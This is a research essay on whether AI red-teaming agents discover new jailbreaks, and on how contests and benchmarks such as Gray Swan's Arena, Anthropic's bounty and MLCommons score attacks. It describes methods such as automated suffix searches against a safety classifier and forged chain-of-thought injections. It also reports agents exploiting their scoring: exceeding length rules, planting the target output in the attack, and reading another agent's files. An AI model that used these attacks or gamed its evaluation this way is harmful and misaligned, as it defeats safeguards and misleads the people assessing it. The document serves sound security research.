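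Finally, the team should run both arms on a model that it knows to be vulnerable, since by Kaur's reasoning, finding no successful attacks means little unless the same procedure can break an unsafe model. In *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, an adaptive attacker designed to learn by trial and error never received any reward against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of robustness.

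## Whether automated attackers invent or recombine

In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated red teamers "often repeat known attack strategies". AI attackers have improved much since then, and in 2026 several teams reported that theirs had discovered new attacks. Success rates can't show whether an attack is new, because adapting a known technique to the target can make it succeed far more often. Better evidence would be a record of where each attack came from or a test of how well the attacker does without earlier work to draw on, and one of the teams published both.

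### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (March 2026, since updated) is about improving GCG, the automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply. People had already published dozens of variations. The researchers gave the job to coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which write the program that searches for the string rather than the string itself. Most of these programs need access to the target's internal calculations, so they suit models that attackers can run on their own computers.

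The agent started with working code for 33 published methods and a list of how well each had performed. It then repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new variant, ran it within a fixed computing budget and checked the score. Every variant went into the collection, so later ones could build on it.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent practised on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested its programs on 40 others, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best published method got 19 of the 40 past the safeguard (47.5 percent), and the agent's best program got 32 past it (80 percent). That program came from the second of two independent runs of the loop; the best program from the first run reached 75 percent. (An appendix gives 40 percent for the first run's best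 program, probably a leftover from an earlier version of the paper.) The researchers report the program with the highest attack success rate from each run, so part of the agent's lead may come from selecting programs on the same 40 requests used to score them.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker had to make it print one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' best programs succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82 percent for the best published method. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. They had practised on three unrelated models, trying to make them output random strings. The researchers had already tuned 25 published methods to get the 82 percent result, running 100 trials on each with Optuna, a standard tool for choosing a program's settings, so ordinary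 tuning of a single method doesn't explain the gap.

### Taking the library away

An agent that invents its improvements should do almost as well with few earlier methods to draw on, while one that mostly recombines earlier methods should do much worse. To test this, the researchers reran the random-string task with GCG as the only starting method.

They measured progress by the loss, which is lower when the target model is more likely to produce the string the attacker wants. The string consists of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after the attack and the tokens before it:

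$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i$$

(The paper's definition leaves out the division by *T*, but its published algorithms include it, and the reported values fit an average.) A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce the string. A loss of ℓ corresponds to a typical probability of *e*⁻ℓ per token, which makes the results easier to read:

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with GCG only |
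|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89% per token) | 2.12 (12% per token) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35% per token) | 6.03 (0.2% per token) |

Both agents did far worse without the library. The strongest published method had a loss of 3.78 at its default settings, and tuning lowered the published methods' loss to about 1.4. Starting from GCG alone, Opus 4.6 beat the strongest method at its default settings but not the best tuned one. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and made little progress.

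This is good evidence that the agents depended on earlier work, but how much they depended on it is uncertain. The agents in the "GCG only" condition could draw on more than GCG. They had internet access, and Opus 4.6 found a published method called Probe Sampling online and downloaded a small extra model to run it. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped the run and rewound it. Even without these sources, the agents' training data probably covered many of the 33 methods, since all but two date from 2025 or earlier. An agent with no knowledge of earlier work would presumably have done even worse.

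The comparison is also biased in the other direction. Agents with the full library started from the strongest published method, while the others started from GCG, which is much weaker. The agents that started from GCG could have finished behind even if they were equally inventive. A third condition, with the strongest method but not the other 32, would show how much of the gap comes from the better starting point and how much from having more methods to combine.

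### The ancestry of each version

The researchers also recorded what each version of the agents' programs was built from. Claude wrote 124 versions in its random-string run against the model Qwen2.5-7B, and by the paper's counts, at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier version.

Version 82, which had the lowest loss, was one of 46 tuned variants of version 26, which merged two of Claude's earlier attempts. Both attempts were based on an attack published in 2024, and one also borrowed an adjustment from another attack of the same year.

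New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a search that had stopped improving, for example by replacing a few tokens at random. None of them produced the best result in the random-string run, where the best version that used one had a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for version 82. The program that reached 80 percent against the safeguard model did use one, iterated local search. But the paper cites a 2003 handbook chapter for that idea, so it was already known in optimisation and new only to this family of attacks.

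It is also unclear how much iterated local search helped. The program that reached 75 percent didn't use it, and instead combined two published methods with a small new scheduling rule. The gap between that program and the 80 percent one is only two of the 40 requests. Running the 80 percent program without iterated local search would be a better test.

Two agents built on different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm. The two versions differ only in a few settings, so they should count as one discovery. The researchers suspect that the algorithm is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. One would expect this convergence if the agents were recombining, since both had the same parts and the same scoring rule.

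### Shortcuts around the evaluation

Some of the agents' apparent progress came from exploiting the scoring. In one of the safeguard runs, Claude ran out of real improvements at around version 95. It then made its strings longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and began each search from the previous best answer. The loss on the practice request fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but these versions did not do well on the held-out requests. They make up about half of the run's 189 versions, according to the lineage record.

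GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The attack string was longer than the string the model had to output, so the search could start with that output already in the attack. The resulting program had a loss of 0.04 on held-out strings, lower than the best programs from Claude and Kimi. Testing on held-out strings couldn't expose the trick because it works for any string. But the program did worse than the best tuned published method on Meta-SecAlign, where the task was different. The researchers told the agent to stop using the trick and left the program out of the main comparison. Although the shortcut improved the score without improving the search, it may have been one of the more original ideas in the study.

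Testing on new examples of the same task and testing on another task each caught a different kind of cheating, so a claim of automated discovery needs both tests.

### How both statements about novelty can be true

The researchers write in the abstract that AI agents can discover "novel algorithms" for attacking language models, and in the discussion that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". These statements are compatible because they use different definitions of novelty. Version 82 differs from all 33 published programs, so it is new as a complete algorithm. But it contains no new principle, because almost everything in it comes from the library.

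In the terms used for prompts, version 82 is closer to a new template than to a new technique. The failure mode is probably also old, because the published methods and the agents' programs exploit the same weakness: a search can find strings that push a model towards a chosen output. A fix that made models ignore such strings would stop both.

Recombining known techniques can still change how secure a developer should think a model is. Meta-SecAlign resisted the best of the published methods, even after careful tuning, on 18 percent of the instructions, but it resisted the agents' programs on none. The researchers argue that every new defence should face at least this kind of automated search. They also advise people who publish attacks to compare them with well-tuned older ones, because beating an old attack at its default settings can make a new one look more original than it is.

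The researchers suspect that their set-up held the agents back. An agent could only run a complete attack and look at the result, whereas a human researcher tries out half-formed ideas and studies how they fail. The researchers therefore call their results a lower bound on what research agents can do. This is a fair claim about performance, since a better set-up might well produce stronger attacks. The set-up could plausibly explain the lack of new ideas too, but this is untested. Another possibility is that combining and tuning old methods kept lowering the loss, so the agents had little reason to try anything riskier.

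### New skills from failed attacks

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, published in August, describe an attacker that writes ordinary prompts. It starts from 16 "skills", written procedures for disguising a request, which the team distilled from documented jailbreaks such as role play, translation and encoding. (ASTRA, by contrast, started with an empty library.)

The system first tries up to ten of these skills on each harmful request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looks for patterns in the failures and writes a new skill by refining an existing one, combining two, or "discovering" one that the library doesn't cover. The system keeps the new skill if it gets an answer to at least one request that no earlier attempt had.

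Across five target models, adding this second stage raised the average success rate from 56.7 to 74.2 percent on the benchmark AdvBench and from 54.5 to 67.9 percent on HarmBench. But it also raised the maximum number of tries per request from 10 to 30. Wen and colleagues tested other attacks with both limits, and averaging their results over the same five models shows how much extra tries can achieve on their own:

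| Attack | AdvBench, 10 tries | AdvBench, 30 tries | HarmBench, 10 tries | HarmBench, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |

TAP, PAIR and ReNeLLM don't build a library of new strategies, yet they gained between 10 and 18 percentage points from the extra tries. JailbreakSkill's average gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points are in the same range, so they are weak evidence that the new skills mattered. The results for GPT-5.4 on AdvBench are much more convincing, because JailbreakSkill's success rate rose from 13.9 to 62.5 percent while the other attacks gained between 9 and 16 points.

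The team could spend the 20 extra tries on the original 16 skills. Each request had faced at most ten of them, so an old skill that the system hadn't yet tried might have achieved some of the successes credited to new skills. This comparison would be similar to a library-removal test, which would not suit this system because it has to start from something.

"Discover" has a narrow meaning here. When deciding whether to keep a new skill, the system compares it with its current library but not with published attacks. Wen and colleagues' example of a novel strategy is presenting a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete. Their 16 starting skills already include two that ask the model to complete unfinished code or an unfinished table, so the strategy looks like a new version of a known technique.

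If two discoveries in a row bring no improvement, the system has to refine or combine existing skills instead. The main results don't show how much discovery, refinement and combination each contributed, so readers can't tell whether the discovered skills did better than the refined ones.

Seven of the new skills were reusable. With one try per request on previously unseen requests, they succeeded 36.2 percent of the time on the models that had led to their creation, and averaged 40.6 and 25.6 percent on two other models. Their success was therefore not just luck with particular prompts, but a reusable skill can still be a known technique.

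### GPT-Red and the fake chain of thought

OpenAI's July 2026 account of GPT-Red mentions no starting library. The company trained GPT-Red through self-play against several defending models, which learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find others. Diversity rewards instead push an attacker away from its own earlier prompts. Under either method, the attacker can earn its reward with a technique that is already public.

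OpenAI writes that an early version of GPT-Red found "a novel class" of attacks, which it calls fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. The attack imitates these notes in text that the model reads, so that the model treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

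Those figures show that the attack worked and that OpenAI largely fixed it. The account describes no comparison with a library of known attacks to test whether the attack was new. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team told MIT Technology Review they had never seen this class of attack, so they apparently judged its novelty by what they remembered seeing.

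A very similar attack was already public by July 2026. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had described it in March in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, under the name CoT Forgery, and they too called it novel. According to the MIT Technology Review article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, it had won OpenAI's red-teaming hackathon in August 2025. The article adds that other researchers at OpenAI say GPT-Red found its version by itself around the same time.

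These facts have three possible explanations. GPT-Red may have discovered the attack before anyone submitted it to the hackathon. It may have independently rediscovered the attack later, without having seen the entry. Or its training may have included descriptions of the attack. OpenAI could probably rule out some of these explanations by publishing when the attack first appeared in GPT-Red's training logs and when the training data ended.

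Ye and colleagues also investigated why the attack works, which helps in judging whether it reveals a new failure mode. They sent 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests when asked plainly or through standard jailbreaks, but with about 60 percent when the requests came with forged notes that sounded like the model's own reasoning. Notes that gave an absurd reason for complying succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for notes that gave a plausible one. When another model reworded the notes to keep the argument but remove the resemblance to the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

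Researchers have concluded that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, and largely ignore the markers meant to separate a user's words from a web page or the model's own notes. This confusion about who is speaking also predicted the success of ordinary prompt injections. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the model's internal state showed the least confusion to 70 percent where it showed the most.

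If they are right, fake chain of thought is a fairly new technique that exploits an old failure mode. Making models track where text comes from would stop both fake chain of thought and ordinary injections. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but it is unclear from the lower success rate whether the model now tracks sources better or has learned to recognise this kind of forgery. Testing GPT-5.6 with kinds of imitated speakers that were absent from its training would help distinguish the two.

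OpenAI's other results measure GPT-Red's strength. On scenarios it had not trained on, it found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. It also beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had simply instructed to act as an attacker, on ten data-theft scenarios. The second comparison resembles a removal test, because the instructed model lacked GPT-Red's training. It shows that the training produced a better attacker, but the improvement could come from using known techniques more skilfully. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed such injections in September. It would also be useful to compare these, by date, with earlier work.

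### Evidence to publish with a claim of discovery

A team that says its system discovered an attack should publish the attack's lineage. For each claimed discovery, the record should include:

- the earlier versions and published methods it was built from
- the kind of change: new settings, a recombination or a new component
- the results before and after the change, on held-out examples and on a different task
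- everything the system had access to, including web pages and other agents' files
- the date on which the attack first appeared

*Claudini* comes close to this. Its researchers released the code for all the attacks and instructed the agent to log the key idea behind every version. An agent may describe an old idea in new words, though, so a person should check the log against the code and the literature. A company that withholds its attacks for safety reasons could still publish the dates and the closest known matches.

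If the record lists a new component, the team should rerun the attack without it. If the attack succeeds on 80 percent of requests with the component and 78 percent without it, the component contributes little to its success.

Library-removal tests work best with several conditions, all with the same budget and no internet access:

| What the system starts with | What a much worse result than with the full library would suggest |
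|---|---|
| The strongest known method alone | It needs a variety of methods to combine |
| One basic method | It needs the variety, the head start or both |
| No methods, only the task and the scoring rule | It needs earlier work in some form |

None of these conditions removes what the model learned in training. To control for that, the team can choose a technique published after the model's training data ends, leave it out of the library and see whether the system arrives at it. The team should repeat the run many times, because five runs without a success are still compatible with a 45 percent chance of success per run. A system that does arrive at the technique has rediscovered it independently.

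## How leaderboards, contests and bounties shape what is found

Most leaderboards, contests and bounties reward attacks that work, whether or not they are new. A sensible contestant therefore finds one that works and reuses it as often as the rules allow. Testers also have little reason to spend time recording where an attack came from if nobody rewards them for it.

### From attempts to a rank

The security company Gray Swan runs many of these contests. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules for one in spring 2025, in which people competed for $171,800 by attacking AI agents. A participant's attempts became a rank in four steps:

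1. The participant chose an anonymous model and a forbidden behaviour, such as revealing confidential data, and attacked.
2. A panel of AI judges decided whether the attempt was a "break", meaning a success. Participants could appeal to human experts.
3. The participant's first break for that model and behaviour earned a point. Further breaks of the same pair earned nothing.
4. Gray Swan added up the points and ranked the participants, using speed to settle ties.

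The third step stops participants from collecting points by repeating an attack on one target, but they can still repeat it on every other target. If a contest has ten models and nine behaviours, a template that works on every model-behaviour pair is worth 90 points. A participant who then finds a different technique gets no points for it, because there are no pairs left to break. The points also don't reflect effort, since someone who needed 10,000 attempts can score as many as someone who needed 100. None of the steps compares a break with attacks that were already known.

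Gray Swan describes a contestant who tied for first place with 924 unique breaks but came fourth when the tie was broken by speed. At least four people must have had that score, so 924 was probably the maximum. If so, the top contestants were ranked only by how quickly they reached the maximum.

The prize money in the 2025 contest followed the same pattern. About 76 percent went to leaderboards for the most breaks or to pools divided among all breaks. Another 15 percent was for the first person to break every behaviour in a weekly round on a given model, which favours speed and breadth. Only the prizes for over-refusals, where a model rejects a harmless request, required each participant's entries to be "meaningfully distinct" from each other. Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning* contest also gave each person one point per behaviour on each model.

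### Points for failure modes

Suppose another contest has ten models and ten behaviours, for a total of 100 model-behaviour pairs. Team North writes one role-play template that breaks 60 of them. Team South breaks 24, but exploits six failure modes, two of which are missing from the reference library.

| | Team North | Team South |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 2,000 |
| Successful attempts (one per pair) | 60 | 24 |
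| Distinct failure modes | 1 | 6 |
| Failure modes missing from the library | 0 | 2 |

North wins by 60 to 24 if each successful attempt earns a point, but South wins by 6 to 1 if only distinct failure modes count.

Counting only failure modes has a cost too. North's template works on more than half of the pairs, so developers should probably fix it first, yet it would earn no more than a failure mode that worked once. A contest can pay for both. If a team breaks *c* pairs through *d* failure modes, its score could be

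$$\text{score} = d + w(c-d)$$

where *w* is the value of using a failure mode again on another pair. With *w* at 0.1, South wins by 7.8 to 6.9. North wins if *w* is above about 0.12. Organisers would have to choose *w* before the contest, because it determines whether people spend their time spreading an attack or looking for another one.

Someone also has to decide which breaks share a failure mode, and contestants will want to split their breaks into as many failure modes as possible. This makes scoring slower and more expensive than counting pairs.

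If organisers paid only the first person to find each failure mode, later finders would have no reason to report it. The organisers would then lose the counts of how many testers found each one, which they need to estimate how many remain undiscovered. A small payment for independent rediscoveries would encourage later finders to report them. Gray Swan's 2025 rules banned participants from sharing breaks until 30 days after the contest, which helps to keep their findings independent.

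### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran to test filters that screen users' messages to a model and the model's answers. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. It invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbreaking experience, and about 183 took an active part.

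Participants had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many they got the model to answer. An answer counted if a grading model gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. These rules were designed to reward a single technique that works on every question, so the bounty was a poor way to find many different failure modes.

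Anthropic received 113 reports and analysed 85, leaving out 28 that were not applicable, attacked the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. The account of this process includes no rule for cases where two people submit the same technique.

No report had answers to all ten questions. The main strategies in the best reports were rewording the questions in innocent terms and drawing out very long answers that earned points just for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that both strategies mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters, much as some of the coding agents in the previous section exploited how they were graded. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none had answers to more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

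One report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. It didn't count as a universal jailbreak because the error was not a weakness in the filters. Anthropic still needed to know about the flaw, but counting the questions answered could not distinguish it from a jailbreak.

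### A few people and a few templates

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the website where it holds its contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first contest on the relaunched site offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest's scoring rules may differ from those of 2025. Gray Swan planned to give contestants new scenarios to attack every week until 2 November, but an old attack template may work on those too.

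The best evidence of how contests shape what is found comes from a prompt injection contest with 464 people and 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues report a prize pool of $40,000 but not how much each successful attack earned. They removed an attack from the data only if it exactly copied another on the same model and scenario, so changing one character was enough to make it count again. They knew that some participants had used the same strategy many times, but left these repeats in because they weren't sure how to remove them fairly.

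The 50 most active people, about 11 percent of the participants, accounted for roughly 88 percent of both the attempts and the successes. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text, the largest group had 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one person, so a count of successes would record one template as 63 discoveries.

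Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the number of successes on each model against the number of attempts. These plots count a reused template every time it works, while a discovery curve would count it once. The lines rose steadily throughout the contest, but this does not show that testers kept finding new weaknesses. Some lines became steeper when someone found a template that worked widely, so a burst of successes could follow from a single discovery.

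The researchers had language models describe the strategies people had used, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which a model and the researchers then reduced to 27 strategies. The most successful was fake chain of thought, which appeared in 13,878 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues published this strategy in March 2026, four months before OpenAI presented it as a discovery by GPT-Red. Contest logs can therefore be a valuable part of a dated library if someone labels them.

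Testing may become concentrated among even fewer people. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. If the same few people keep entering contests, their favourite techniques will have even more influence on what is found.

### Other ways to pay

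Some contests have tried to reward something besides the number of breaks. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the shortest successful prompt for each challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This gave people a reason to keep working on a challenge after someone had solved it. It also encouraged them to remove everything an attack didn't need, which makes its technique easier to identify. However, a short version of a known attack would beat a longer, completely new one.

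*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which attackers tried to extract secrets from protected models. The best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. Of the 163 registered teams, 35 broke at least one defence. The scoring rule rewards efficiency, but it also penalises failed experiments, so it may discourage people from trying unfamiliar ideas.

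LLMail-Inject, a contest in which 224 teams attacked an email assistant, gave extra points for solving a level early and for solving one that few other teams had solved. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), the teams made 370,724 submissions. The bonus for rarely solved levels is useful at that volume because software can calculate it. But it is only a rough guide to novelty, since few teams may solve a level that takes patience rather than a new technique.

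Gray Swan's DEF CON 33 contest came closest to paying for new ideas. Judges awarded four $250 prizes to the submissions that impressed them most, and according to the announcement, more interesting attacks would do better. The judges could reward an attack for being unusual even if it worked only once. But without a library of known attacks to check against, they might also reward an old technique that none of them had seen.

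### How a fixed set of attacks ages

Successful contest attacks often become a benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them all on every model. More of these attacks came from weaker models, because more attacks had succeeded against them. The set included 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

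This made the benchmark much easier for the strongest model. Only about 67 of the attacks, or 2.5 percent, worked on Opus 4.5, and at least a third of those had been written against Opus. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. A contest that gives one point for any break scores a success against Opus the same as a success against Qwen, even though attacks that beat Opus are rarer and tend to work on more models.

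Models do better on a benchmark once their developers train on it. Suppose a set has 200 attacks, with ten techniques in 20 wordings each, and 40 of them work on a model. The developer trains on the set, and only two work on the next version. The success rate would fall from 20 percent to 1 percent whether the model had become resistant to the ten techniques, had learned to recognise only these 200 texts, or had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests.

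The developer can distinguish them with two more tests. Rewording the ten techniques would show whether the model had learned more than the original texts, and putting harmless requests in the same templates would show whether it now refuses too much.

The ranking also becomes less useful. If two of 200 attacks work on one model and four work on another, the attack success rate is twice as high on the second model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

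### How MLCommons chooses and scores its attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to keep a ranking useful for longer. The benchmark tests known techniques by design. The MLCommons consortium takes the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and doesn't develop any itself.

Its taxonomy divides single-turn jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. The benchmark has 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. For each attack, the team tried different settings on about 15 practice prompts and kept the settings that succeeded most often against three models. The team later dropped one attack from the results because the judge couldn't score it properly.

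MLCommons chose its harmful requests from about 12,000 public prompts. It kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favoured the ones that most models had handled safely. Two people picked 24 for each of 11 types of harm, or 264 in total. Models can answer these requests harmfully but usually don't, so a jailbreak can still raise the rate of unsafe responses.

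Each system receives every request in its plain form and again inside a jailbreak. The benchmark then calculates a "resilience gap":

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate on plain requests} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent with plain requests to 18.65 percent with jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the plain requests as a control, readers might attribute the full 18.65 percent to the jailbreaks.

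Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of attack. Role play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8 percent of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text did so 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time.

Systems also receive a grade, which is "Excellent" if at most 0.1 percent of their responses are unsafe. Otherwise, the grade depends on how a system's unsafe rate compares with that of a reference system. It is "Very Good" if the rate is no more than half the reference's and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference's. A model that answers many harmful requests without any jailbreak may have a small gap but a bad grade.

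Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have misread disguised responses. Recognition could be a sign that the jailbreaks are ageing, but the results can't show which explanation is right.

The judge's errors are a more serious problem. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because a perfectly safe model would then be rated unsafe 37.9 percent of the time, twice the measured average under attack. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores, and Maple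 and colleagues advise against treating the scores as precise.

### Hiding the attacks or replacing them

MLCommons keeps secret which attacks it uses, along with the finished prompts, the code and the judge models, so that developers can't train on the test. It tested only open-weight models, partly because testing a company's own service would have given the company a copy of the prompts. The protection is incomplete because the 264 plain requests come from a public collection. MLCommons plans to use its private collection in future.

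Jailbreak Distillation, a method published in 2025, replaces a benchmark's prompts. It runs existing attack algorithms against a few development models to generate a large pool of prompts, then selects an effective subset as the benchmark. When developers may have trained on that subset, the operators can rerun the process to get a new one. Maple and colleagues mention the method as a way to resist contamination, which happens when test prompts end up in training data.

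Replacing the prompts helps show whether a model has learned a technique or just memorised examples. But the new prompts come from known attack algorithms, so they are new mainly in their wording. The operators have to add new algorithms for the test to keep up with new techniques.

Changing a test also makes it harder to follow progress. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and is 7.57 in the current one. Maple and colleagues warn that this drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Running some of the old attacks alongside the new ones, with the same judge, would give the two versions a common point of comparison.

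Secrecy makes novelty harder to check. Readers of the MLCommons results can't tell how old each attack is or whether a model's developer could have trained on it.

MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Maple and colleagues list timestamped submissions among the measures that can settle disputes and preserve credit for researchers. For example, a tester could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of an attack, a short code calculated from its text, and show the text only to an auditor. The auditor could recalculate the code and confirm that the tester had the attack when the fingerprint was published. This would settle which of two testers had the attack first, but the auditor would still have to compare the attack with a reference library to tell whether it was new.

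Such audits are at an early stage. In one review so far, a member organisation of MLCommons examined the attack code, which is useful but less independent than a review by an outsider. An auditor could also publish the year each attack first appeared, to help readers judge the age of the test without revealing the prompts.

### What rankings do well

Contests and leaderboards still have advantages over a collection of written findings, most obviously that they let people compare models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests can help people who are choosing between models to understand the risks, and that they show what determined attackers can do to models that resist known attacks. In the prompt injection contest, the attack success rate was 17 times as high on the weakest model as on the strongest, a difference that a list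 of attacks would not have revealed.

Prizes also attract testers whom a company might never have hired. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The 2025 contest offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to achieve a break. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its bounty and estimates that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, which is roughly $20 an hour.

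Fixed sets of attacks also work as regression tests. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because people had written 344 of the attacks against it. But excluding those attacks would still leave its rate at about 37 percent, even if all 344 had worked.

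### What to report beside the success rate

A ranking can keep these advantages and still show whether testers found anything new. Beside the ASR, a report should give:

- the number of distinct failure modes, how the team separated them, and how many successes each one had
- the share of successes that match a dated library, at a stated level (wording, technique or failure mode), and the share that nobody could classify
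- the effort, including the number of people, their working hours, the number of attempts and the cost of any automated attacker
- the discovery curve, with the number of failure modes found only once or twice

Current reports contain parts of this:

| | Anthropic's bounty | Prompt injection contest | MLCommons benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct failure modes | Two main strategies in the best reports | 27 strategies, not sorted by failure mode | Results by attack category, chosen in advance |
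| Match to a dated library | Names two known jailbreaks that were absent from the successes | None | All attacks known, but their dates withheld |
| Effort | About 183 people and 4,720 hours | 464 people and 271,588 attempts | The same test for every model |
| Discovery curve | None | Successes only | Not applicable to a fixed test |

The prompt injection contest's organisers could fill most of the gaps in its measurement of novelty without collecting new attacks. They have already labelled the strategies in each attempt and know who made it. They could plot the number of distinct strategies against the number of attempts, and count how many strategies only one or two people had used successfully. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have the full dataset, so they could also compare the successful attacks with a library of attacks known when the contest began.
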